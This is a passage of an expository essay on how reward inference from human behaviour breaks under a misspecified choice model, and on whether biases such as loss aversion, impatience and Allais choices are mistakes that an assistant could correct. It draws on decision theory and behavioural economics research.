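| Model the system assumes | When it finds the right optimal policies | When it ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The person is optimal | Only if she really is | Not guaranteed even if she is |
| Boltzmann | If the best actions are always her most likely ones, and she sometimes takes each of the others | If the only error is in β |

The Boltzmann model is therefore robust to almost any pattern of lapses, as long as a person's most frequent choice is the right one. The driver who takes the slower ring road on 80% of mornings violates this condition. A third common model, maximum causal entropy, assumes that people also value variety in their choices. The reward inferred with this model ranks all policies correctly if the model's only error is in how much people value that variety.

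None of the three models is robust to any error in the discount factor or in the assumed effects of actions. Skalse and Abate conceded that this might only reflect their all-or-nothing standard, and that a nearly correct discount factor would presumably give a nearly correct ranking. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they found that this guess fails in the worst case.

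STARC measures how far apart two reward functions are. It first removes everything in each reward function that doesn't affect how it ranks policies, then scales what is left to a standard size. The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. A model is ε-robust to a kind of person if the system's estimate is always within ε of that person's true reward function. The model must also be able to account for anything the person might do, and must give estimates within ε when it is correct.

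Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann model is robust if and only if the person behaves exactly as the model would predict for someone whose reward function is within ε of her own. The ring-road driver, for instance, behaves like someone who would give up ten minutes to use that road. The system can tolerate her mistake only if adding that preference would change her reward function by no more than ε. The Boltzmann model can reproduce almost any behaviour given some reward function, so the system will interpret nearly every bias as a preference the person doesn't have. The condition limits how large that preference may be.

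They then show that the condition fails for any model whose predictions change smoothly with the rewards, as the Boltzmann model's do. For such a model, no limit on the error in the predicted policy, however tight, can guarantee a distance below 1. At β = 1, a driver who values the coast road 0.01 units above the motorway takes it on 50.2% of mornings, compared with 49.8% if she values it 0.01 units below. An error of half a percentage point can therefore reverse the estimated preference. Excluding small reward functions doesn't help, because adding a large constant to every reward makes the function large without affecting any choice.

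An error in the discount factor can do as much damage. Skalse and Abate explain this with an example in which a person gains reward at one step and loses it at the next, as with a loan. Suppose her discount factor is 0.89, so she is indifferent to borrowing 890 units now and repaying 1,000 at the next step. A system that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 would calculate the loan's value to her as −10. To explain her indifference, it must infer that borrowing itself gives her 10 units of reward. If her discount factor were 0.899 instead, a loan ten times larger would produce about the same error.

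If the system also plans with 0.9 and the loan stays the same, the two errors cancel, and it values the loan at zero as she does. The mistakenly inferred liking for borrowing causes errors when the developer corrects the discount factor or the loan's terms change. A reward function is supposed to be more useful than a copy of someone's behaviour in these very cases.

Errors about the effects of actions work the same way. An even chance of winning or losing 1,000 is worth nothing on average, but raising the chance of winning to 51% makes the bet worth 20. Skalse and Abate also describe two reward functions that are indistinguishable on a slippery grid, although on a grid with good grip one rewards going right and the other rewards going left.

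### What counts as a small error

These theorems don't contradict those of Hong and colleagues, because the two sets of theorems are about different quantities. The table compares the two quantities for a driver choosing between the coast road and the motorway.

| True advantage of the coast road | Inferred advantage | Squared distance | STARC distance | Reward lost per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
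| 1 | 10 | 81 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.0004 | 1 | 0.01 |

Skalse and Abate criticise squared distance for failing in both rows, since it is large when the system recommends the right road and tiny when it recommends the wrong one. STARC distance is small in the first case and large in the second. Skalse and Abate prove that a small STARC distance guarantees a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. But in the second row that gap is only 0.01, so even the maximum STARC distance corresponds to a loss that the driver would hardly notice.

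Some of these reversals can be harmful. A driver who takes the coast road on 50.2% of mornings may be almost indifferent, or she may care a great deal and choose very carelessly. If β is 0.0025, an advantage of 4 units for the coast road produces that percentage, and she loses 4 units per trip if the preference is reversed. The STARC result is most worrying for people whose choices are very noisy even when the outcome matters to them.

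STARC also does not detect the inflated preference in the first row, which would matter if an assistant had to weigh the driver's wishes against her passenger's.

The theorems also differ in how many people they cover. Under Skalse and Abate's definition, a model fails if the system confuses even one pair of reward functions, no matter how well the system does on all the others. They point out that a developer can exclude unlikely reward functions and ask whether the model is robust for the rest. If the person's reward function belongs to this smaller set with 95% probability, and the system searches only within the set whenever it can, the guarantee holds with at least 95% probability. In their 2023 paper, they note that the result about discount factors no longer applies if only one transition ever carries a reward. Hong and colleagues fixed everything about the reward function except one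 number in their experiments, which may be why they saw no catastrophes.

So the positive results depend on knowing a lot about the person's reward function in advance. People are unlikely to have a taste for borrowing that exactly offsets an error in a discount factor, and a system that treats such tastes as improbable can avoid inferring them. A neural network with millions of parameters can represent many strange reward functions. The theorems don't establish whether training prevents it from learning them, so that has to be tested empirically.

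Both teams avoid guaranteeing that an agent will perform well in new environments. Hong and colleagues explain that some environments amplify even small errors in the reward function, so any such guarantee must assume something about the environments the agent will act in.

### Does measuring β remove the conflict?

Skalse and Abate find that the Boltzmann model tolerates any error in β, while Ghosal and colleagues find that overestimating β does serious harm. The results differ because of how freely the system can adjust the size of the rewards. Suppose a driver has a true β of 0.35 and values the coast road 4 units above the motorway. A system that assumes β = 1, with unlimited data and any reward function available, infers an advantage of 1.4 units and still recommends the right road. The system in Ghosal and colleagues' study couldn't shrink the rewards this way because its candidate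 reward functions all had the same overall size.

This helps explain why Chan and colleagues found that assuming a Boltzmann chooser can be worse than learning nothing. Their system fixed β at 10 and chose among 64 candidates, so it had little ability to shrink the rewards. Fitting β to each bias would probably have removed much of the damage, as it did for some biases in Ghosal and colleagues' study.

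Measuring β doesn't remove every error in reward inference. It didn't help Ghosal and colleagues infer rewards from optimists' demonstrations. The 2023 theorem may explain why, since changing β can't correct an inference when bias makes a bad action the most frequent one.

The two studies also scored their systems differently. Chan and colleagues used log loss, while Ghosal and colleagues used the reward an agent would lose by acting on the estimate. Suppose a system gives 1% probability to the true reward function and 99% to another with the same optimal policy. Its log loss is 4.6, which is worse than the 4.2 it would get by treating all 64 candidates as equally likely. But an agent acting on the more probable candidate would lose no reward. So "worse than learning nothing" describes the system's beliefs, and an agent acting on them may have done better than that. Rerunning Chan and colleagues'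 simulations with a measured β and reporting both scores would show how much of the conflict remains.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites simulations by Chan and colleagues as evidence that a less misspecified model reduces the error in the reward function. Those simulations support the claim, but it doesn't always hold. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' algorithm assumed partial return, it learned better from raters trained to follow regret, whose answers didn't fit the algorithm's model but carried more information.

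Work on RLHF from 2025, such as Kallus's, has tried to make the learner less sensitive to errors in the descriptive model instead of making the model more accurate. The learner doesn't assume a particular curve relating reward differences to preference probabilities, which protects against mistakes about the shape of the noise. But it will still learn the wrong ranking if raters usually prefer the worse of two replies, because any curve that rises with the reward difference treats the more popular reply as the better one.

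## Which departures from rational choice are mistakes, and who decides?

A driver who learns that the ring road is five minutes slower will probably be glad that her assistant stopped sending her there. Someone who turns down favourable bets may be much less glad to learn that her assistant has been accepting them for her. The assistant can't tell from a more accurate descriptive model which of them is making a mistake. Economists and philosophers have argued about such cases since the early 1950s, mostly without AI in mind.

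### Four disputed cases

| What the person does | What an assistant does if this is a mistake | What it does if this is a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion: turns down an even chance of winning 150 or losing 100 | Accepts the bet | Declines it |
| Risk aversion: takes a certain $2,000 over an even chance of $10,000 | Takes the chance | Takes the $2,000 |
| Impatience: plans to save from next month, then spends the money when the month comes | Moves the money into savings on payday | Leaves it in her account |
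| Allais choices: prefers a certain prize to a slightly risky larger one, but prefers the larger one when both are unlikely | Changes one of the two choices | Keeps both |

Loss aversion depends on what a person counts as a loss. Two gains of $500 add up to $1,000, and so does a loss of $200 followed by a gain of $1,200, but people don't feel the same about them. Bell and colleagues report that instructors at Harvard Business School made students consider only their final wealth, which removed the difference. They ask whether it is right "to force students to think one way if they feel another way", and answer that it can't be. They would rather show students the tendency and let them decide whether to keep it.

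Risk aversion is often consistent with expected utility theory. If a second $5,000 is worth less to someone than the first, she can refuse a fair bet without breaking any axiom. A refusal is harder to judge when it conflicts with her own earlier answers. Bell and colleagues imagine a Ms Smith, whose answers about money imply that she should prefer an even chance of $10,000 to a certain $2,000. She would still take the $2,000, because she would feel terrible if she gave it up and won nothing. They suggest asking what she would pay to avoid that feeling. Suppose her earlier answers make the gamble worth $3,500 to her. Taking the $2,000 then makes sense only if avoiding the regret is worth more than $1,500 to her. On reflection, she may or may not find that it is worth far less.

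Steady impatience breaks no axiom either. The saver in the table is different because she reverses her plan, so an assistant can't follow both the judgement she makes in advance and the one she makes on payday. One idea is to treat her past, present and future selves as separate people and add up their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that somebody would have to choose how much weight each self gets, and that the approach ignores what makes her one person.

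The French economist Maurice Allais devised choices of the last kind. Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays on rationality, gives a version with two questions. Many people prefer a certain $24,000 to a 33 in 34 chance of $27,000. They also prefer a 33% chance of $27,000 to a 34% chance of $24,000. The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, so let winning nothing have a utility of 0, and let a and b be the utilities of $24,000 and $27,000. The two preferences then require

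a > (33/34) · b

0.34 · a < 0.33 · b

Multiplying the first line by 0.34 gives 0.34 · a > 0.33 · b, which contradicts the second. So no utility function for money can satisfy both, however cautious the person is.

The second question is equivalent to the first with a draw beforehand that gives her a 34% chance of getting to choose. Under the axiom of independence, and its close relative the sure-thing principle, the draw shouldn't change her answer, because she gets nothing in the other 66% of cases whatever she picks. But the axiom doesn't determine which of her two answers is wrong. An assistant that treats the pair as a mistake could make her cautious both times or bold both times, and would need some other reason to choose between them.

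### What people think after hearing the arguments

Allais put choices like these to the statistician Leonard Savage in Paris in 1952, and Savage's answers violated his own axiom. On reflection he changed one of them and wrote that he had corrected an error. The Big Questions' *The Noble Savage* (2010) quotes his defence, in which a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio because the total of $2,228.41 seems hardly more. He then realises that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it. Savage granted that preferences are subjective and in an important sense can't be wrong, but the car buyer has found a mistake by his own standards.

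Allais thought the axiom was at fault. According to Heukelom's *A history of the Allais paradox* (2014), he and Savage never found common ground because they disagreed about what an axiom is. Savage took it as a general characterisation of choice, while Allais took it as an exact empirical claim that observations could refute.

Slovic and Tversky (1974), in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, asked 29 subjects to make a pair of Allais choices, read an argument for doing the opposite, and choose again. Those who had broken Savage's axiom read his case for it, and those who had obeyed it read Allais's case against it. Breaking the axiom was still the most common pattern afterwards. This was a weak test because the group was small and the money was hypothetical, but economists have since repeated it with 147 people playing for real money.

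In the larger test, 60 people broke the axiom before reading an argument and 61 broke it afterwards, but many people switched between obeying and breaking it. Of the 60, 32 switched to obeying it, while 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it began to break it. Nearly all of those 33 moved to the pattern that Allais defended. Some people had initially broken the axiom in the opposite direction, for which nobody offered an argument. Sixteen of them switched to obeying it, and only two people switched from obeying it to breaking it in that direction.

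Asking people to reflect on their choices can identify some mistakes, since they tend to drop a pattern that has no argument in its favor. It works less well on the Allais pattern, because many people followed whichever argument they had just read.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked subjects whether they wanted their choices to obey certain axioms. 83% wanted to obey the sure-thing principle, but three quarters of these subjects then broke it. When the researchers pointed out the conflict, 34% of those subjects changed their choices, 16% gave up the axiom, and the rest did neither. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are mostly errors.

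One method tests whether people endorse a general rule, and the other tests whether they endorse it in a particular case. Someone may accept the rule without seeing what she would have to give up in a particular case, and someone who rejects it in a particular case may not have understood the explanation. A developer who wants to correct the Allais choices could therefore get permission by asking people about the rule, and one who wants to leave them alone could ask about the case. Baron argues that such experiments can't settle what the standard should be, because a standard based on what people accept can no longer serve as a benchmark for their biases.

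### Setting aside only identified errors

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) proposes a way to judge what is good for people without first deciding what they really want. It keeps a person's choices as the standard but lets an economist discard those made under an identifiable error. One of its examples is an American in London who looks left and steps in front of a car coming from the right, which nobody would take as evidence that he wanted to be hit. The evidence of error should come from outside the choice, for instance from research on attention or memory. Otherwise, the economist could discard any choice she disliked.

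They then rank x above y if the person never picks y in the remaining situations where both are available. If she picks x in some of these situations and y in others, they leave the two unranked. A patient whose choice of lung cancer treatment depended on the wording would get no ranking unless an economist could show that one wording made her misunderstand the figures. The saver's plan and her payday spending would also go unranked.

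This caution makes the method safe but often uninformative. It corrects the pedestrian and the driver on the ring road, whose mistakes concern facts, but gives little guidance on the four disputed cases. In those cases, an assistant using the method would have to ask the person or leave things as they are.

Many behavioural economists want to work out what someone would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach treats a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts her choices. They find no support in psychology for this inner agent. Suppose someone takes cake when the cafeteria puts cake at the front, and fruit when it puts fruit there. Even with perfect information, attention and self-control, she might feel more like cake when she sees it first,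 without making any mistake in her reasoning. If so, removing her errors doesn't uncover a fixed preference between cake and fruit.

The objection applies to much of reward inference. Researchers who model people's biases assume that correcting for them leaves a single reward function. Bleichrodt and colleagues made the same assumption when they corrected patients' answers.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that an economist can correct for mistakes without believing in an inner rational agent. The economist only has to think that some choices, such as those based on false beliefs, are poor evidence of what benefits the person. Bernheim and Rangel's method doesn't need such an agent either, because it doesn't require the remaining choices to be consistent. These replies work well for errors of fact but are less convincing when the only evidence of a mistake is that two choices conflict.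 The economist then has to assume that the person would be consistent if they reasoned properly, which is the assumption in dispute.

### Preferences that depend on the question

Lichtenstein and Slovic questioned a student about two bets whose average payoffs were almost identical, at about 385 and 386 points.

| | Bet A | Bet B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 11 in 36, to win 1,600 points | 35 in 36, to win 400 points |
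| Chance of losing | 25 in 36, to lose 150 points | 1 in 36, to lose 100 points |
| His three bids | 500, 650, 550 | 400, 400, 400 |
| Times he chose it over the other | 0 | 3 |

A system would infer that the participant prefers bet A if it learned from his bids, and bet B if it learned from his choices. He gave each answer three times, so neither looks like noise. When Lichtenstein asked, he said he was satisfied with his bids and choices. If he stood by all of them, she could sell him A for 550 points, swap it for B, which he chose over A, and buy B back for 400. He would then be 150 points poorer and have no bet.

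Bell and colleagues are not sure that people should worry about such trades. Most people rarely deal with analysts who would exploit them, and someone who knows about the risk may choose to live with it. They think people don't start out with orderly utilities that an analyst can uncover, but that it can be useful to construct them. The analyst first asks the client to compare a few simple hypothetical outcomes. Where the comparisons conflict, the client reconsiders and revises them. If this goes well, they gradually build a utility function, which the client must then trust enough to use in the real decision.

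Bell and colleagues admit that the result may be consistent without being truthful. Suppose a Mr Johnson can't choose between A and C. The analyst invents an option B, and he comfortably prefers A to B and B to C, so he concludes that he prefers A to C. Bell and colleagues suggest that the analyst also look for an option D such that he just as comfortably prefers C to D and D to A. If she finds one, the first conclusion came from the choice of intermediate options rather than from anything Johnson already wanted.

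This approach avoids much of the objection to an inner agent, because the client helps build the standard and can reject it. But it needs a conversation with the client, so it can't be used with only recorded trips or purchases. Developers who steer raters towards a preference model hope to do so without changing the reward function. If Bell and colleagues are right, there may be no complete reward function beforehand, and each question used to infer it may help to create it.

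### Aligning AI systems to stated axioms

Some AI researchers conclude that observed behaviour is the wrong thing to copy. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, describe alignment as reducing a distance:

minimise ‖f(θ) − g(ω)‖ over θ

Here θ stands for the AI system's parameters, ω is the target, and f and g put the two in a form that allows comparison. Alignment is *empirical* if the target is observed human behaviour, as in RLHF. It is *prescriptive* if the target comes from axioms stated in advance. Their examples of prescriptive alignment include Constitutional AI, in which developers write down principles for a language model, and the rule-based rewards used to train DeepSeek-R1 to reason. (This use of "prescriptive" concerns the AI system's target, not a person's choices.)

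Rodemann and colleagues mainly argue that data about people contain errors that don't shrink as the data grow. The sample may leave some people out, others may refuse to answer, and those who do answer may tend to agree or to pick the first option. A developer who surveyed only drivers on the coast road would overestimate how much the public likes the sea, even with a million answers. Rodemann and colleagues object to empirical alignment before a system is deployed because these biases become part of the model and are hard to separate out. They support using observations of people to adjust a system after deployment.

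These are good reasons to collect better data, but a perfect sample would still include loss-averse people, and nobody would know whether to correct them. The claim that bears on mistakes is that people are reasonably good at defining rational axioms and rather bad at following them. Nielsen and Rehbeck's results fit this claim well, but Slovic and Tversky's don't, since many of their subjects rejected the axiom after someone had explained what it required.

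Rodemann and colleagues use "axioms" for both the axioms of decision theory and the contents of a language model's constitution, which are very different. The axioms of decision theory require a person's choices to be consistent with each other but don't specify what she should want, so an assistant can't use them to decide whether to take the coast road. A constitution does include views about what people should want, and its authority depends on who wrote it and why anyone should accept it.

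### Doubts about both the description and the standard

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject rational choice both as a description of people and as the standard for correcting them. To describe people, they propose *resource rationality*, the idea that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. A modeller who accepts this has a reason to expect some mistakes and not others, and she can give more weight to choices that people made after longer thought. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that resource rationality may get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. If it does, that is because it is itself a normative assumption. But a modeller who is free to decide how heavily to weigh the effort of thinking can make almost any choice look sensible.

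Zhi-Xuan and colleagues begin their case against expected utility theory as a standard with its requirement that preferences be complete. Given any two options, a rational person must prefer one or be exactly indifferent. They describe someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to rank the two without being indifferent, because a small pay rise in one country would decide the choice for an indifferent person but probably wouldn't for her.

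A reward function gives each option one number, so it can't leave two options unranked. One alternative is to give each option a range. If staying is worth between 40 and 60 and moving between 45 and 55, the ranges overlap and the system can leave the two unranked.

Defenders of completeness reply that a trader could exploit a person with incomplete preferences through a series of swaps. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite recent work showing that she can protect herself by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. They add that expected utility theory does not cover where preferences should come from or which are acceptable, and that maximising most utility functions takes more computation than anyone can carry out.

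They suggest modelling a choice in three stages instead of as a single score. A person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs the standards against each other where she can, and then decides. The driver might judge two roads by scenery, time and safety, and care more about time on a morning when she is late. A system that kept the stages separate would not have to treat her change of road as noise or a change in taste.

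"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" argues that a reward function is good enough for a route planner, because people readily trade one value against another when they buy groceries or plan a trip. In its view, a general assistant should instead meet the standards of its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. A good assistant helps a person understand a hard choice without pretending to know which option is better, and it recognises that the person's values can matter more than their immediate request.

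Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' paper is broad, and they say they don't aim to argue decisively for any one thesis. Their account of a good assistant doesn't establish whether a particular refusal to bet is a mistake, but it does imply that the assistant should be slow to decide this by itself.

### Who should set the standard?

Axioms are the same for everyone, and a developer can't easily bend them to suit her own tastes. But they may lead a system to correct a choice that reflects a concern the modeller left out. Suppose the person in the Allais example would feel worse about winning nothing after giving up a certain $24,000 than about winning nothing in a long shot. Let $0 have a utility of −0.4 in the first case and 0 in the second, and let $24,000 have a utility of 0.96 and $27,000 a utility of 1. Both of the person's choices then maximise expected utility, since the certain prize beats the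 risky one by 0.960 to 0.959, and the 33% chance of $27,000 beats the 34% chance of $24,000 by 0.330 to 0.326.

A modeller could make almost any choice count as rational by describing the outcomes more finely. Bell and colleagues don't think every departure should be redescribed as rational, but they have no rule for deciding which ones should. The axioms can't provide one, because they apply only after someone has described the outcomes. Małecka notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern, who axiomatized expected utility theory in 1944, didn't regard the axioms as rules that people ought to follow.

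The person's reflective judgement seems a better authority on her regret, since nobody else feels it. The experiments show how much her verdict can depend on the argument she reads. This is a serious problem if the assistant that needs her permission to correct her also writes the arguments. She may also agree because she is tired or doesn't want to seem irrational.

Developers have to make some of these decisions, because every reward inference method needs normative assumptions that behaviour can't supply. Jarrett and colleagues, for example, set the clinicians' rewards themselves. A developer's own view of a sensible life may then enter the model as a technical setting that the people it affects will never see, so they can't argue with it as the Harvard students could with their instructors.

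A public procedure would make such decisions visible, though a majority can be wrong about a minority. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a language model that can write copyrighted stories. Most would say yes, but the copyright holders might reasonably object, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving them a veto. They also suggest that when people disagree about what is harmful, the views of those most affected by the harm should sometimes count for more.

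A public body could not rule on every bet that someone turns down, but it could set general rules, such as requiring an assistant to ask before it overrides a refusal. The person could then decide her own case, and the axioms would still help to find the choices worth asking about. This would be slower than automatic correction, and people would probably tire of the questions.

### What evidence could decide a case?

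Departures from rational choice are easiest to call errors when they come from mistaken beliefs. Bell and colleagues tend to treat incoherent probability judgements as errors to correct, but they are much less sure about incoherent utilities. Even beliefs can be hard to separate from values. Cutting one cancer risk from 18% to 14% spares four people in every hundred, while cutting another from 4% to 2% spares only two, yet the public may prefer the second cut because it halves the risk. This preference looks like an arithmetic error, but someone could argue that anxiety is a real harm and that halving the risk relieves more of it.

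To test for loss aversion, an assistant could describe the same bet as a change in the person's total wealth. If she then accepts, the original wording probably caused her refusal, although this doesn't prove that the new wording is the right one. The assistant could also find out whether losing 100 would leave her short of rent. If so, her refusal can be explained without a bias.

There is more reason to favor the saver's plan if she will give something up to protect it. She might put money in an account that charges for early withdrawals, much as Evans and colleagues' Sophisticated walker takes a longer route to avoid the doughnut shop. This is evidence that she regards her payday spending as a lapse. A saver who always refuses such accounts may like having the money available, or may not foresee that she will spend it.

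For the Allais choices, researchers could give the same people both arguments, in different orders and some weeks apart. If a person's answer stays the same, there is more reason to respect it than if it changes to match whichever argument they heard last.

Sometimes an assistant can act without deciding what counts as a mistake. Bell and colleagues describe a client who can't say whether a figure in the analysis should be 10, 15 or 20. If the advice would change only at 40, the uncertainty doesn't matter. Similarly, the bet to win 150 or lose 100 is worth taking as long as losses really matter to the person less than 1.5 times as much as equal gains. If careful questioning places this ratio between 1 and 1.3, the assistant can accept the bet without knowing the exact value, but if the range is 1.2 to 2, it should ask her.
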